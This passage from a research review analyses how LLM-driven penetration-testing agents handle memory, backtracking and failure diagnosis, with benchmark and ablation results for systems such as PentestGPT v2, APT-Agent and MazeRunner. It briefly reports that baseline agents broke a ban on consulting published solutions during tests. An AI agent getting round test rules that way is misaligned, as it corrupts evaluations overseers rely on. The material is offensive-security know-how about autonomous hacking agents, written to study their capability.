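The failed runs are more informative, though there are only a few. Transcripts of the three stalled runs with Kimi K2.5 show what the agent overlooked while it kept varying a failing tactic.

On Bob, the agent had a foothold on the machine and spent about six cycles on variations of one idea for gaining more rights. It never found the logins that led to full control. In the first Tr0ll run, it found a file whose name was the password, but it tried the file's contents instead and then guessed passwords for about ten cycles. In both runs, the agent didn't act on a useful clue that was available to it.

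The second Tr0ll run did involve forgetting. For roughly the first two thirds, the agent rescanned the login service and reanalysed a recording of network traffic as though it had never looked at either. It then found the address of a page on the website, mistook it for a location in a program's memory, and spent the rest of the run in a debugger.

Lovelace and colleagues conclude that poor choices, rather than lost evidence, limited these runs. This fits the first two runs better than the third, which they judge by what finally stopped it, even though forgetting had used up most of the run by then. With better memory, the agent might have reached the address sooner, although it could still have misread the address.

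To see how the newer system fails, they ran it three times on Enigma, which needs a much longer attack. They used Claude Opus 5, allowed up to 60 decisions, and left the memory layer off. Each run had one discovery task, 24 to 26 enumeration tasks, and 27 to 32 tests. Only one run's final record contains any exploit tasks, four in total, and none of the runs gained a foothold. (One of the three had to restart from an earlier point after the target crashed, which erased an exploit task.)

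Again, no discovery task repeated an earlier task's objective, but the agent went back to the same two services 20 to 25 times per run. Each return followed new evidence, so Lovelace and colleagues think the Supervisor was subdividing its work rather than forgetting it.

That is plausible, but these runs don't rule out a retrieval problem. After 50 tasks, most of the detailed results must have been outside the Supervisor's view. A planner that can't see its findings together may keep asking small questions because it can't combine the answers. Rerunning Enigma with the memory layer on would help settle this, and Lovelace and colleagues call it the obvious next experiment.

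Even a good account of a failure may not lead to a new plan. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tests agents on visual puzzles unrelated to security. After 24 failed attempts at a puzzle about unscrewing bolts, an agent tried again from the same starting position with no history, its ordinary history, or a structured account it had written of what it did, why it probably failed and what to try next. The type of memory had no detectable effect on whether it finished. In all 24 accounts, the agent blamed the execution or a lack of clear observations. It proposed continuing the failed plan in 15 of them and a different plan in none.

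The agent treated every failure as what this report calls an execution error. An agent that does this in a penetration test will keep correcting its commands, no matter how complete its record of the attack is.

### Notes that agents write but don't read

Peng and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They call memory management a key factor in how well these agents perform and the primary reason many of them fail. They base this on logs from their comparison of 13 systems, rather than on an ablation of memory.

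Several of the weaker systems had a memory that barely worked. Tinyctfer, which scored 68, often wrote notes but read them in only two of its runs. In one it was summing up at the end, and in the other the notes led it to keep trying the wrong kind of attack. CHYing (40) has a tool for saving findings, but its code never gives any agent access to it. CHYing also cuts the history to the last ten messages, and it repeated earlier work on complex challenges.

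Cruiser (42) checks for something worth saving only every sixth round, so it misses most findings from the rounds in between. H-Pentest (48) starts condensing its history at just 6,400 tokens, and loses clues before the agent has time to follow them up.

The better examples add the record to the model's context automatically. SickHackShark (77) inserts its notes before every model call, and Peng and colleagues credit this for its success on the challenge that requires exploiting two weaknesses. LuaN1aoAgent (83) does the same with a graph of evidence and confirmed weaknesses, which helped it on a hard challenge where it had to combine several findings. But on an easier challenge, it failed to use information it had already collected from the home page.

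Agents with better memory didn't always score higher. CTFSOLVER came first with 88, although it has no way to compress its history. It gives each agent a small task and few rounds, so the context rarely overflows. XBow-Competition has no special record either, only the conversation history and its coding agent's built-in compression, yet it tied with SickHackShark. Web challenges may be short enough for agents to manage without a special record.

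Whether a record helps also depends on what it keeps about a failure. When one of Tinyctfer's attempts failed, the system recorded only that the site had blocked it, which let the model avoid repeating the attempt but not correct it. The plain agent built on Claude Code kept the site's full reply, which showed what the site would not accept, so the model could correct its next attempt.

Peng and colleagues tested the effect of removing a related feature, the collections of attack knowledge that some agents can search. Four of the six systems they tested scored higher without their collections. Cruiser improved the most, from 42 to 57, because the example passwords in its collection had kept it from finding the right login. The collections came from outside the attack, so the result is not direct evidence about an agent's own findings, but it shows that retrieval can make an agent worse.

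### A log of failed commands

Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *APT-Agent*, tested an agent with and without its memory. The agent, built on GPT-4o, chooses a stage of the attack, writes a command, and condenses the output into a result and a suggested next step. For each step of exploitation or of copying out data, a log records only the step number, the exact command, and whether it succeeded. The software puts the log for the current stage into every new prompt, so the model doesn't have to look it up.

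A second component corrects names. GPT-4o often invented names for attack modules in Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks. Ordinary code takes the last part of the invented name, x, and compares it with the corresponding part, y, of each of 3,253 real modules:

similarity(x, y) = 1 − d(x, y) / max(length of x, length of y)

Here d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn x into y. The code picks the closest match, restores the full name, and fills in some missing settings. This component keeps exact names correct where the model would get them wrong, but it isn't a memory of the attack.

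In one example run, the agent's first attack on a web server failed and went into the log. The model then chose a different attack but gave it the wrong name. The code corrected this execution error before the command ran, and the agent got in. The log helped with recovery by steering the model away from the attack that had already failed.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on seven services of Metasploitable 2, with ten runs for each.

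| Version | Successful runs (of 70) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full APT-Agent | 59 | 84.29% |
| Without the name corrector | 50 | 71.43% |
| Without the log | 46 | 65.71% |
| Without either | 38 | 54.29% |

The log added 12 successes without the name corrector and 13 with it, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on the corrector. This is the clearest evidence so far that a record can raise an agent's success rate.

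The comparison with other systems is less useful for judging memory, because APT-Agent beat them even without either component. With the same model, Script Kiddie succeeded in 48.57% of runs and the original PentestGPT in 18.57%. Li and colleagues also counted a PentestGPT run as a failure if it needed more than three human interventions, which is a harsh rule for a system designed to work with a person.

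They compared the log with other kinds of memory too, using five runs for each:

| What the model saw of its past | Duplication rate | Successful runs (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 40.48% | 2 |
| Condensed results only | 49.15% | 2 |
| Periodic summaries | 68.75% | 1 |
| Log of commands and outcomes | 16.67% | 5 |

The agent repeated itself more than twice as often with the full conversation as with the log, although the conversation presumably contained the same commands and outcomes. If it did, the facts were already in the context window, and the difference lies in how well the agent retrieved them. Five runs are very few, but the result fits what Peng and colleagues saw in their logs.

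The log discourages repetition but doesn't prevent it, because no code rejects a command that has already failed. One run against the remote-login service failed because the agent kept issuing duplicate commands while looking for the target file. Li and colleagues also report that, on one service, the log cut the average number of steps in this final stage from 52 to 3. The average of 52 is hard to reconcile with their stated limit of 30 steps per stage.

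### Where the results conflict

Lovelace and colleagues also used Metasploitable 2, which makes the two studies easier to compare. Claude Opus 4.8 solved it in three decisions in every trial, with or without extra memory, while GPT-4o without a log failed in about a third of its runs. The tasks differed, though. Li and colleagues assigned a particular service and required the agent to retrieve a file, while Lovelace and colleagues accepted any way of taking control of the machine. Still, a log of failures is of little use to an agent that needs only three decisions.

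The two experiments also removed different things. Without its log, APT-Agent had no lasting record of the commands it had tried. The autonomous PentestGPT kept its full database in both conditions, and the memory layer only gave the Supervisor another way to reach old entries. The findings are therefore compatible. APT-Agent did better with some record than with none, while PentestGPT already had a sufficient record and didn't benefit from more access to it.

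The disagreement about why agents fail is harder to resolve. Peng and colleagues blame memory, while Lovelace and colleagues lean towards planning, and both rely on reading transcripts. They may partly be labeling the same failure differently. If Tinyctfer writes down a useful finding and never reads it, Peng and colleagues count that as a memory problem, while Lovelace and colleagues might call it a failure to connect relevant findings to a next step. More storage won't help in either case, because the finding is already stored.

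None of these experiments includes the case where a record would be most useful, in which an agent finds a password on one machine and needs it much later on another. APT-Agent doesn't keep a log of reconnaissance, because that stage always worked in the tests. Its results show that a record can prevent repetition on a single machine, but not whether one would help an agent backtrack in a large network.

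### Showing the model less

One larger test changed only the information given to the model. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) introduces TermiAgent, which arranges its memory as a tree, with the target machine at the root, its services as branches, and possible attacks branching from the services. When the agent works on one attack, the software shows it only the entries between that attack and the root. The planner gets a broad summary of these entries, and the component that writes commands gets more detail.

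TermiAgent, running Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, solved 118 of 230 machines. Each machine had one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones, and counted as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded. When the software put the whole tree into the context instead, TermiAgent solved 39. The drop was largest on machines with eight services, where most of the tree is irrelevant to any one attack.

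For comparison, removing TermiAgent's library of ready-made exploits reduced the total only from 118 to 83. With Qwen3-30B, the only model tested in this ablation, selecting the right part of the record mattered more than having extra exploits. A stronger model might perform better with the whole tree.

Selection can reduce the number of rounds an agent needs without changing which tasks it can solve. Intentest has a component that searches graphs of past attacks, built from other people's reports, and suggests what to try next. Wang and colleagues found that it reduced the average number of rounds by about 33% on successful medium-difficulty tasks and 48% on successful hard ones, but the agent could solve the same tasks without it.

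TermiAgent's method also suits its test machines particularly well. Each has a single weakness, so nothing the agent learns from one service is needed to attack another. In a network like GOAD, a password found in one branch may be needed in another, and a model shown only its own branch would miss it. PentestGPT v2 is designed to avoid this by keeping short summaries of the other branches and reopening the relevant ones when the agent finds a new login.

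## Can search rules make an agent leave a failing path in time?

An agent can see all its earlier findings and still keep trying variations of a tactic that doesn't work. Some researchers therefore move part of the decision to leave a path from the model to a rule in the scaffold.

The simplest rules limit the number of failures. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) describes a scaffold that marks a task as failed after five invalid commands. This prevents endless loops, but the agent may abandon a good route only because it kept getting the syntax wrong. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a stricter rule, in a system that plans attacks for defence exercises. Once an exploit has failed, the software never retries it from the same position, though it may try it from another. This saves time, since each action takes 10 to 20 minutes. But a model doesn't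 carry out an exploit the same way every time, so one that failed once might succeed if retried.

Agents also leave too early. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), some agents gave up on hacking challenges prematurely, while others kept repeating the same failing commands. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes stopped after a few failed hypotheses about a software vulnerability. A rule that only made agents leave sooner would reduce repetition but make early exits more common.

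PentestGPT v2 (Deng et al., February 2026) gives each path a difficulty score meant to distinguish failing paths from slow ones.

### Tools, tree and memory

PentestGPT v2 is a single agent with three additions: a tool layer, an attack tree and a memory store.

The tool layer gives the model 38 security tools with typed interfaces. Each interface lists the inputs a tool accepts, the conditions required to run it, and the format of its results. Code checks the inputs first and can catch many wrong settings before they reach the target. The layer also contains the skills with scripted fallbacks and a searchable collection of tool documentation and attack methods. Deng and colleagues kept solutions to the test machines out of that collection.

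The attack tree holds facts, untested ideas and completed actions. Code maintains it, so the model can't lose a branch by rewriting the tree, as it could in the original PentestGPT. When the agent captures a machine, the code starts a new subtree there and passes any credentials the agent found to ideas elsewhere in the tree that might require them.

The memory store is a database of hosts, services, credentials, sessions and vulnerabilities. For each decision, code selects the entries relevant to the current branch. It condenses the context once the window is 40% full and removes older material above 70%. The 40% figure comes from a test on 50 short instructions, in which accuracy fell from 94% to 78% at 60% load and to 61% at 80%. The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are old, so the right threshold may have changed.

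### The difficulty score

Deng and colleagues call the score the Task Difficulty Index, or TDI:

TDI = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| H, remaining steps | The model's guess of how far the goal is, rescaled across the active branches |
| E, evidence | The average strength of the findings along the path |
| C, context load | The share of the context window in use |
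| S, past success | The success rate of earlier attempts on the branch, smoothed so that a few attempts can't push it to 0 or 1 |

The evidence score is fixed at 1.0 for a working login or a shell on the target, 0.8 for a confirmed vulnerability with an available exploit, 0.5 for a plausible weakness, and 0.3 for speculation.

The number of remaining steps is the least certain input. In 50 logs from GOAD, the model's guesses were off by 4.2 steps on average. It was much better at ranking the branches, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect ranking), so the code rescales the guesses to give 1 to the active branch with the highest guess and 0 to the one with the lowest. However, a branch gets 0 even when every branch is hopeless, so H can help the agent choose between branches but can't be used to tell when all of them are bad.

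On each branch, the agent gathers more information if the score is above 0.6 and commits to an attack if it is below 0.3. For scores in between, the model receives the score and its four parts and chooses what to do.

Suppose a branch looks long and has weak evidence and few successes, with H = 0.7, E = 0.4, C = 0.3 and S = 0.2. Then

TDI = 0.21 + 0.18 + 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.61

The agent gathers more information. Suppose it finds strong evidence of a weakness close to the goal, so that H falls to 0.2, E rises to 0.9 and S rises to 0.5, while C stays the same. Then

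TDI = 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.25

The agent now attacks without having left the branch, so in this example the score corrected the balance between exploring and attacking. Two other rules make the agent leave a branch.

### How the agent leaves a branch

The first rule picks the next place to work. For each candidate, the code computes

promise + √2 · √(ln N / n) − 0.5 · TDI

where N is the number of actions so far and n is the number spent on that candidate's part of the tree. Promise is the chance that the branch leads to a successful attack. The model makes the first estimate, and the code then adjusts it after each result. Three failures in a row would lower it from 0.8 to 0.34.

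The middle term, a standard device in search programs, favours branches the agent has tried less often. After 20 actions, a branch that has received two of them gets almost 1 point more from this term than a branch that has received ten. The difficulty penalty can never exceed 0.5, so the visit count alone can move the agent off an overused path, whatever the difficulty score.

The second rule prunes a branch (the agent stops considering it) when the branch's TDI is above 0.8 after three attempts. If the agent later finds a credential that the branch needed, the code evaluates the branch again. This exception is sensible because, until the agent finds the credential, a branch that needs one can look the same as a branch that can't succeed.

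Failure alone can't get a branch pruned under the published formula. The evidence score never falls below 0.3, so evidence adds at most 0.21 to the TDI. The longest possible horizon adds 0.3 and a success rate of zero would add 0.2, for a total of 0.71. The context window would then have to be more than 45% full for the TDI to pass the pruning threshold of 0.8. With the usual form of smoothing, the success rate (S) would still be 0.2 after three straight failures, and the window would have to be more than 65% full.

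The memory store is supposed to start condensing well before that. Yet PentestGPT v2 pruned an average of 4.2 branches per practice machine. Either the context was often fuller than intended, or the software computes something slightly different from the formula. If the formula is right, a full context window makes every branch look harder, including the correct one.

### What each part added

Deng and colleagues started with a raw shell and a basic prompt, then added the parts one at a time. All versions used GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

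| Version | XBOW challenges | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With the tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With the difficulty score and tree search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With the memory store | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tools helped most on the short web challenges, as one would expect if wrong commands cause most failures there. On GOAD, agents improved only with search and memory.

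The XBOW column is harder to reconcile with the division into Type A failures (missing ability) and Type B failures (poor navigation). The raw shell failed 46% of the challenges. If about a third of those failures were Type B, as in the earlier sample of logs, fixing them all would gain about 15 points, but adding search and memory gained 17. Search and memory probably also saved some runs from execution errors, for instance by giving the agent something else to try.

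The order of the additions affects how much credit each part gets. Deng and colleagues never tested memory without the tree, or the tree on top of a raw shell. The memory store supplies the tree with summaries of other branches and helps measure the context load, so the last 8 points on XBOW may come from the combination of memory and the tree. The third row also adds the tree, the score and pruning together. Without a tree-only version, the table can't test the paper's conclusion that difficulty-guided search helps more than a tree alone.

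The machine and host counts are small, and they are the best of only three trials. PentestGPT v2's results varied by about one machine between trials, which is as large as the gain from either the tools or memory. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a study that ran one attack scenario 100 times per agent and found success rates from 25% to 85%, depending on the model, so a few trials are weak evidence. The full system's GOAD result is fairly steady, because all three trials captured the same four hosts.

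Comparisons with other systems also do not isolate the effect of the search rules, because each baseline kept its own tools. With GPT-5.2, the best baselines reached 61% on XBOW, nine machines and two GOAD hosts. PentestGPT v2 matched or passed all three figures with only its tool layer. The ablation is therefore better evidence for the search rules than the headline comparison, although it starts from a raw shell, which is more basic than the coding agents in *Baselines Before Architecture*.

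### A fall from 58% to 27%

In their introduction, Deng and colleagues say that difficulty assessment reduced the rate of Type B failures from 58% to 27%, while the Type A rate stayed the same. The evaluation doesn't report the counts behind this result, and it is unclear what the percentages mean, so the drop isn't strong evidence that the score fixes the problem it was built for.

The 58% matches the share of Type B failures among the 200 failed logs, where the other 42% were Type A. If the 27% is also a share of failures, Type A's share must have risen to 73% rather than stayed the same. The figures can't be shares of all attempts, because 58% and 42% add up to 100%, which would mean that every attempt failed.

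The claimed drop from 58% to 27% makes sense if, for every 100 failures before the change, there were 69 afterwards, 42 of Type A and 27 of Type B. Total failures would then have fallen by 31%. The ablation found a drop of similar size on XBOW, where adding search reduced failures from 32% of the challenges to 23%, a drop of 28%. So the claim may well describe a real improvement, but a smaller one than "58% to 27%" suggests. The figures also wouldn't show whether the agent escaped from bad paths or chose fewer of them.

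### Counting changes of path

A comparison of search behaviour comes closer to measuring recovery directly than any of these success rates. Deng and colleagues averaged several measures over the 13 practice machines:

| Measure | Original PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches explored | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Backtracking rate | 8% | 34% |
| Depth before a change of path | 12.4 steps | 5.1 steps |
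| Successful changes | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Peng and colleagues read a high backtracking rate and active pruning as signs that an agent cuts its losses in time.

Successful path changes are more informative than the backtracking rate, because an agent can change paths often and gain nothing. If each explored branch after the first required one change, about 18% of the original system's changes succeeded, compared with 38% of v2's. By this rough estimate, v2 also made more changes.

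But the paper doesn't define any of these terms. It's unclear what the 34% is a percentage of, or what makes a change successful. In security, a "pivot" usually means using one captured machine to reach another, and the word has that meaning in the algorithm too, so some "successful pivots" may be ordinary progress. The paper also doesn't specify how different a new path must be. Lovelace and colleagues, by comparison, don't count a new username, file path, word list or command option as a different approach.

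The comparison is also between two whole systems. Better tools make the next branch more likely to work, so they would increase the number of successful changes of path even if the agent were no better at noticing a dead end. An agent that gets further into a machine also has more chances to change path. To separate these effects, Deng and colleagues would have to compare v2 with and without its search rules, keeping the tools and memory the same.

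They come close in an appendix. While tuning the system with GPT-4o on older practice machines, they varied the weight of the difficulty penalty in the rule that picks the next branch:

| Weight of difficulty | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-tasks completed | 68.4% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 72.1% | 69.8% |
| Backtracking rate | 12% | 21% | 34% | 42% | 51% |

The agent still has the tree and the visit count when the difficulty penalty's weight is 0, so the penalty itself seems to add about 5 points. That's probably a slight overestimate, because the researchers chose the weight that did best on these same machines.

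Backtracking kept rising, while completion peaked in the middle. An agent that backtracked 51% of the time did hardly better than one that backtracked 12% of the time, so a high backtracking rate alone is not a sign of good recovery.

The pruning settings involve a similar trade-off. With the chosen rule, the agent wrongly pruned 2.8% of branches and wasted an average of 4.1 attempts on hopeless ones. Pruning at a score of 0.7 after two attempts cut wasted attempts to 2.1 but raised wrong pruning to 8.4%. Waiting for a score of 0.9 reduced wrong pruning but wasted more attempts. The agent completed between 71% and 74% of sub-tasks with all these settings, so the exact threshold had little effect on completion.

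### Two machines, two outcomes

On Falafel, a hard practice machine, both versions of PentestGPT extracted scrambled passwords from a database. The original version tried to crack them 47 times and failed each time. By then its context had deteriorated, and it never tried another way past the login.

PentestGPT v2 also began with cracking. Repeated failures raised the difficulty score, which led the agent to look for alternatives. Its document collection then supplied a note on a weakness in how the website compared passwords, and the agent used that weakness to log in without cracking anything. Without the note, the agent might have switched to another approach that also failed.

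That is roughly what happened on PlayerTwo, the one practice machine that v2 never solved. The way in is through a custom network protocol with no public documentation. The agent found the right service and created branches to test it. After three attempts failed and the model couldn't estimate how many steps remained, the code pruned the branch.

The branch was hard but solvable. Deng and colleagues say the rule worked as designed, but acknowledge that the score can't distinguish a difficult path from one that needs a new idea, because both produce repeated failures, weak evidence and a long estimated route. A human tester might have stayed and treated the unusual service as a clue, because designers of practice machines seldom build a custom protocol for no reason. None of the formula's four terms represents this kind of judgement.

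PentestGPT v2 also entered a live HackTheBox season in 2025 and solved 10 of 13 new machines, which placed it in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It solved all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the highest difficulty category. According to Deng and colleagues, it ran out of paths to try on the three it missed.

### Diagnosing a failure before switching

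A score can register that a task keeps failing without any information about the cause. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MazeRunner*, describe a system that adds a diagnosis. (They are a different team from the one behind APT-Agent.)

MazeRunner has three model-based agents. The Strategist plans tasks, the Executor carries them out, and the Reviewer examines any task that failed or had an unclear result. A database holds a task graph and a clue graph. The task graph records which tasks depend on others and whether each task is pending, ready, running, completed, failed or blocked. If a task's failure is final, ordinary code marks everything that depended on it as blocked. The clue graph links each finding to the task that produced it and to later tasks that might use it, so a clue from an abandoned branch remains available.

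The Reviewer first decides whether the agent was on the wrong route, made a local mistake such as a bad setting, or lacked something the task required. It then searches the failed output for new clues. The Strategist uses the diagnosis to switch branches, correct the task or add the missing step. The original PentestGPT labeled all three kinds of failure "failed".

Li and colleagues tested MazeRunner on ten HackTheBox machines released between February and April 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each run had a limit of 20 million tokens. In the table, "invalid" commands include technical errors, repetition, and continued attempts after three failures. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts, added together across the ten machines.

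| Model and system | Sub-tasks (of 149) | Machines entered | Full control | Invalid commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, MazeRunner | 71 | 6 | 2 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.5, PentestGPT v2 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 33% |
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 51 | 2 | 0 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MazeRunner | 59 | 4 | 1 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, PentestGPT v2 | 55 | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Code | 49 | 2 | 0 | 32% |

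With Sonnet, MazeRunner got much further than the other two systems, although it had nearly the same share of invalid commands. This suggests that it recovered from mistakes better, rather than making fewer of them. The evidence is indirect, because an invalid command can be either a new error or a failure to recover from an old one. The command counts also cover complete runs, some of which went beyond the token limit.

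With DeepSeek, the pattern reverses. MazeRunner had a much lower share of invalid commands than PentestGPT v2 but completed only four more sub-tasks, all on the same machine. A good diagnosis may not help much if the model can't carry out the corrected task.

These results are probably weak evidence about the difficulty score, because the version of PentestGPT v2 that Li and colleagues tested may not have used it. They describe that version as a derivative of Claude Code that creates sub-agents as it goes, while the February paper describes a single agent with a tree search. The public tool that grew out of the original system by Deng and colleagues now drives Claude Code or Codex.

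Li and colleagues also argue that PentestGPT v2's published results were too high because its agent found other people's solutions online. In their tests, they banned such solutions and discarded everything a system did after opening one. The baseline systems broke the ban at least twice. Discarding the later work is reasonable, but it cut those runs short, so the baselines' scores may understate what they could have done without the solutions.

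### Why runs still failed

The team examined all 56 runs of the three systems that didn't end in full control of the machine. A run could have several causes of failure:

| Cause | MazeRunner (17 runs) | PentestGPT v2 (19 runs) | Claude Code (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning error | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| Forgotten clue | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Premature abandonment | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Code or exploit failure | 9 | 7 | 5 |
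| Failure to find needed information | 1 | 0 | 1 |

MazeRunner had fewer planning errors and forgotten clues but more failures from exploits that didn't work, possibly because it more often got far enough to need one. Li and colleagues offer the same explanation but caution that the counts don't prove it.

Premature abandonment means the agent stopped or switched before exploiting a route it had correctly identified. MazeRunner did this in four of its failed runs and PentestGPT v2 in two. These counts are tiny, but they fit the trade-off in the pruning tests, where an agent that wasted less time on hopeless branches also dropped more good ones.

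Some of MazeRunner's planning errors came from favoring common attacks. On Garfield, a hard Windows machine, it switched paths as intended, trying one familiar method after another. It never reached the unusual route that would have worked because that route wasn't among the paths it considered promising.

### Removing the Reviewer

Li and colleagues also ran an ablation with GPT-5.2 on five machines:

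| Version | Sub-tasks completed | Change in token use |
|---|---|---|
| Full MazeRunner | 73.5% | |
| Without the task and clue database | 58.8% | about 27% more |
| Without the Reviewer | 51.5% | over 80% more |

This result is better evidence about recovery than the ablation of PentestGPT v2. The Reviewer acts only after a task has failed or produced an unclear result, so it can't prevent the first error. Without the Reviewer, the agent used far more tokens and achieved less, as we would expect if it were stuck on failing paths. Some of the benefit may still come from preventing errors, because a clue the Reviewer extracts from one failure can keep the agent from making another error.

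The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers chose five machines that the full system had already broken into with GPT-5.2, and some of those successes probably involved luck that the reduced versions would have needed too. The main results also list five machines that MazeRunner entered with this model, but give its completion rate on them as 68%, not 73.5%. That 5.5-point difference is too small to explain the 22-point drop without the Reviewer, but it is more than a third of the 15-point drop without the database.

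## How much of the gain remains with plain agents and newer models?

Researchers who introduce a scaffold often switch to a newer model at the same time, so a higher score could come from either. Even those who keep the model fixed usually compare their scaffold with other specialised systems or with a bare shell. A plain agent is a harder baseline to beat, because a good coding agent can already write scripts, run them and fix them when they fail.

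On short web challenges, a plain agent comes within about 3 to 10 percentage points of two specialised systems when they use the same model, and changing the model makes a bigger difference than using either system. There is less evidence about attacks on whole networks. The best models of 2026 can complete such attacks, but few researchers have tested the same model with and without a specialised scaffold.

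### Three coding agents on XBOW

In *Baselines Before Architecture* (July 2026), researchers at Kroda Labs ran three general coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, twice each on all 104 XBOW challenges. The agents used GPT-5, with a limit of $0.75 per challenge, and had no attack planner, tree search or long-term memory. The researchers planted a new random flag for every run, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering an old one.

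| Agent | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

Codex averaged 67%, OpenCode 53% and Pi 50%, so the choice of plain agent matters a great deal. Codex may have had an advantage because OpenAI makes both Codex and GPT-5.

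The Kroda researchers think persistence also contributed. OpenCode and Pi often stopped exploring sooner, which left them fewer chances to recover from an early dead end. Codex spent an average of $0.51 on each challenge it failed, while the other two spent $0.17, which fits this explanation. But OpenCode wasn't less active overall, since it made slightly more tool calls than Codex (5,259 against 5,077).

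Codex started fresh on its second pass and solved 11 of the 34 challenges it had failed on its first, so about a third of those failures were within its ability. An agent that recovered better within a run might have solved some of those challenges on the first pass.

The researchers also tried giving Codex security instructions. With a detailed task prompt, it solved 64 challenges in one pass and 58 in the other. With a prompt covering the whole system, it solved 60 and 68. Both versions cost about $5 more per pass than the default. There was no sign of a gain, but two passes per prompt are too few to show that the instructions did harm, and a different prompt might work better.

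Peng and colleagues also found that plain agents do well. They compared 13 specialised systems with two baselines, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, which are coding agents given only simple prompts. Running DeepSeek-Chat v3.2, a model that neither agent's maker had built, the baselines scored 72 and 69 out of 130, higher than nine of the 13 specialised systems. The best specialised systems still did better, and LuaN1aoAgent scored 90 with its knowledge base removed.

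Coding agents probably do well here because attacking a website is largely a programming task. An agent can write a script that sends requests, reads the replies and tries variations. When Peng and colleagues gave CyberStrikeAI fewer tools, its score stayed about the same. Systems that lacked a specialised tool generally wrote Python code to replace it, although this helped less on hard challenges.

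### The gap to two specialised systems

The Kroda researchers compared Codex with the published results of two specialised systems, PentestGPT v2 and MAPTA. David and Gervais built MAPTA in 2025. Its coordinator assigns work to other agents, which carry it out in an isolated environment, and its validator accepts a vulnerability only if there is a working proof.

| Specialised system | Model | Its score | Codex, average pass | Gap | Codex, two passes combined |
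|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT v2 | GPT-5.2 | 85% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

The second gap is smaller than 5.2 points, because that figure compares PentestGPT v2's best result from three trials, 85%, with Codex's average. Deng and colleagues give PentestGPT v2's average as 83%, which is 3.2 points above Codex's. The Kroda researchers' scale treats systems within five points of each other as practically equal.

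The repeated passes show roughly how much of each gap could be chance. With GPT-5, Codex solved 22 challenges in only one of its two passes. If that was luck, a single pass's score would typically vary by about three challenges in either direction. So MAPTA's lead of ten challenges is probably real, but PentestGPT v2's lead of about three could be chance.

Whether or not MAPTA's design helps with recovery, it also reached its score for less money than rerunning Codex from scratch. MAPTA cost $21.38 for the whole benchmark, while the two Codex passes needed to match its score cost $55.42.

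The costs of PentestGPT v2 and Codex are harder to compare because one is reported as a median and the other as an average. Deng and colleagues report a median of $0.18 per challenge for PentestGPT v2, while the Kroda researchers report an average of $0.49 for Codex with GPT-5.2. A few expensive failures raise an average but barely change a median. Codex spent about $0.25 on a challenge it solved and $1.43 on one it failed, so roughly 60% of its total cost came from the fifth of challenges it didn't solve.

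The Kroda researchers did not rerun either specialised system. They also had to repair about 40 challenges before running the full set. If the other teams tested on copies with some broken challenges, their scores are too low and the true gaps are larger.

### What a weak baseline can hide

The measured gain from PentestGPT v2's scaffold also depends on the baseline. With GPT-5.2, the raw shell used as the ablation's starting point solved 54% of XBOW, while Codex solved 80%. Even with the older GPT-5, Codex solved 67%. PentestGPT v2 with its tools and search rules but without its memory store solved 77%, slightly less than Codex with GPT-5.2. The whole scaffold adds 31 points over the raw shell and about 5 over Codex.

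The two sets of runs are not strictly comparable. PentestGPT v2 used extended reasoning, while Codex used medium reasoning effort with GPT-5. The teams also set different spending limits and may have had different versions of the challenges. The 54% seems to be the best of three trials, which makes the raw shell look slightly better than it was.

The raw shell was also limited by the sliding window that Deng and colleagues gave it, which keeps only the recent history and so loses early findings in a long run. Some of the memory store's gain may therefore come from fixing a problem that the baseline introduced and that a coding agent may not have.

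### Newer models in the same scaffold

The Kroda researchers then kept Codex and its default prompt and changed only the model and the spending limit.

| Model | Average pass | Solved at least once in two passes | Cost per pass | Median time per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 81 | $27.71 | 165 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 92 | $50.49 | 106 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 99 | $69.53 | 54 seconds |

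Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 added 25 points, more than twice MAPTA's lead over Codex. The spending limit per challenge also rose, from $0.75 to $1.50 and then $5, but this explains only a small part of the improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges for at most $0.75 each, which is more than GPT-5 solved in two passes combined.

GPT-5.5 seems to have made fewer mistakes rather than recovered from more of them. Over two passes it used 103 million tokens and 4,718 tool calls, compared with 289 million and 6,965 for GPT-5.2. An agent that often made mistakes and recovered from them would probably need more steps. However, part of the reduction comes from having fewer long, failed runs, and a single tool call can run a script that makes many attempts.

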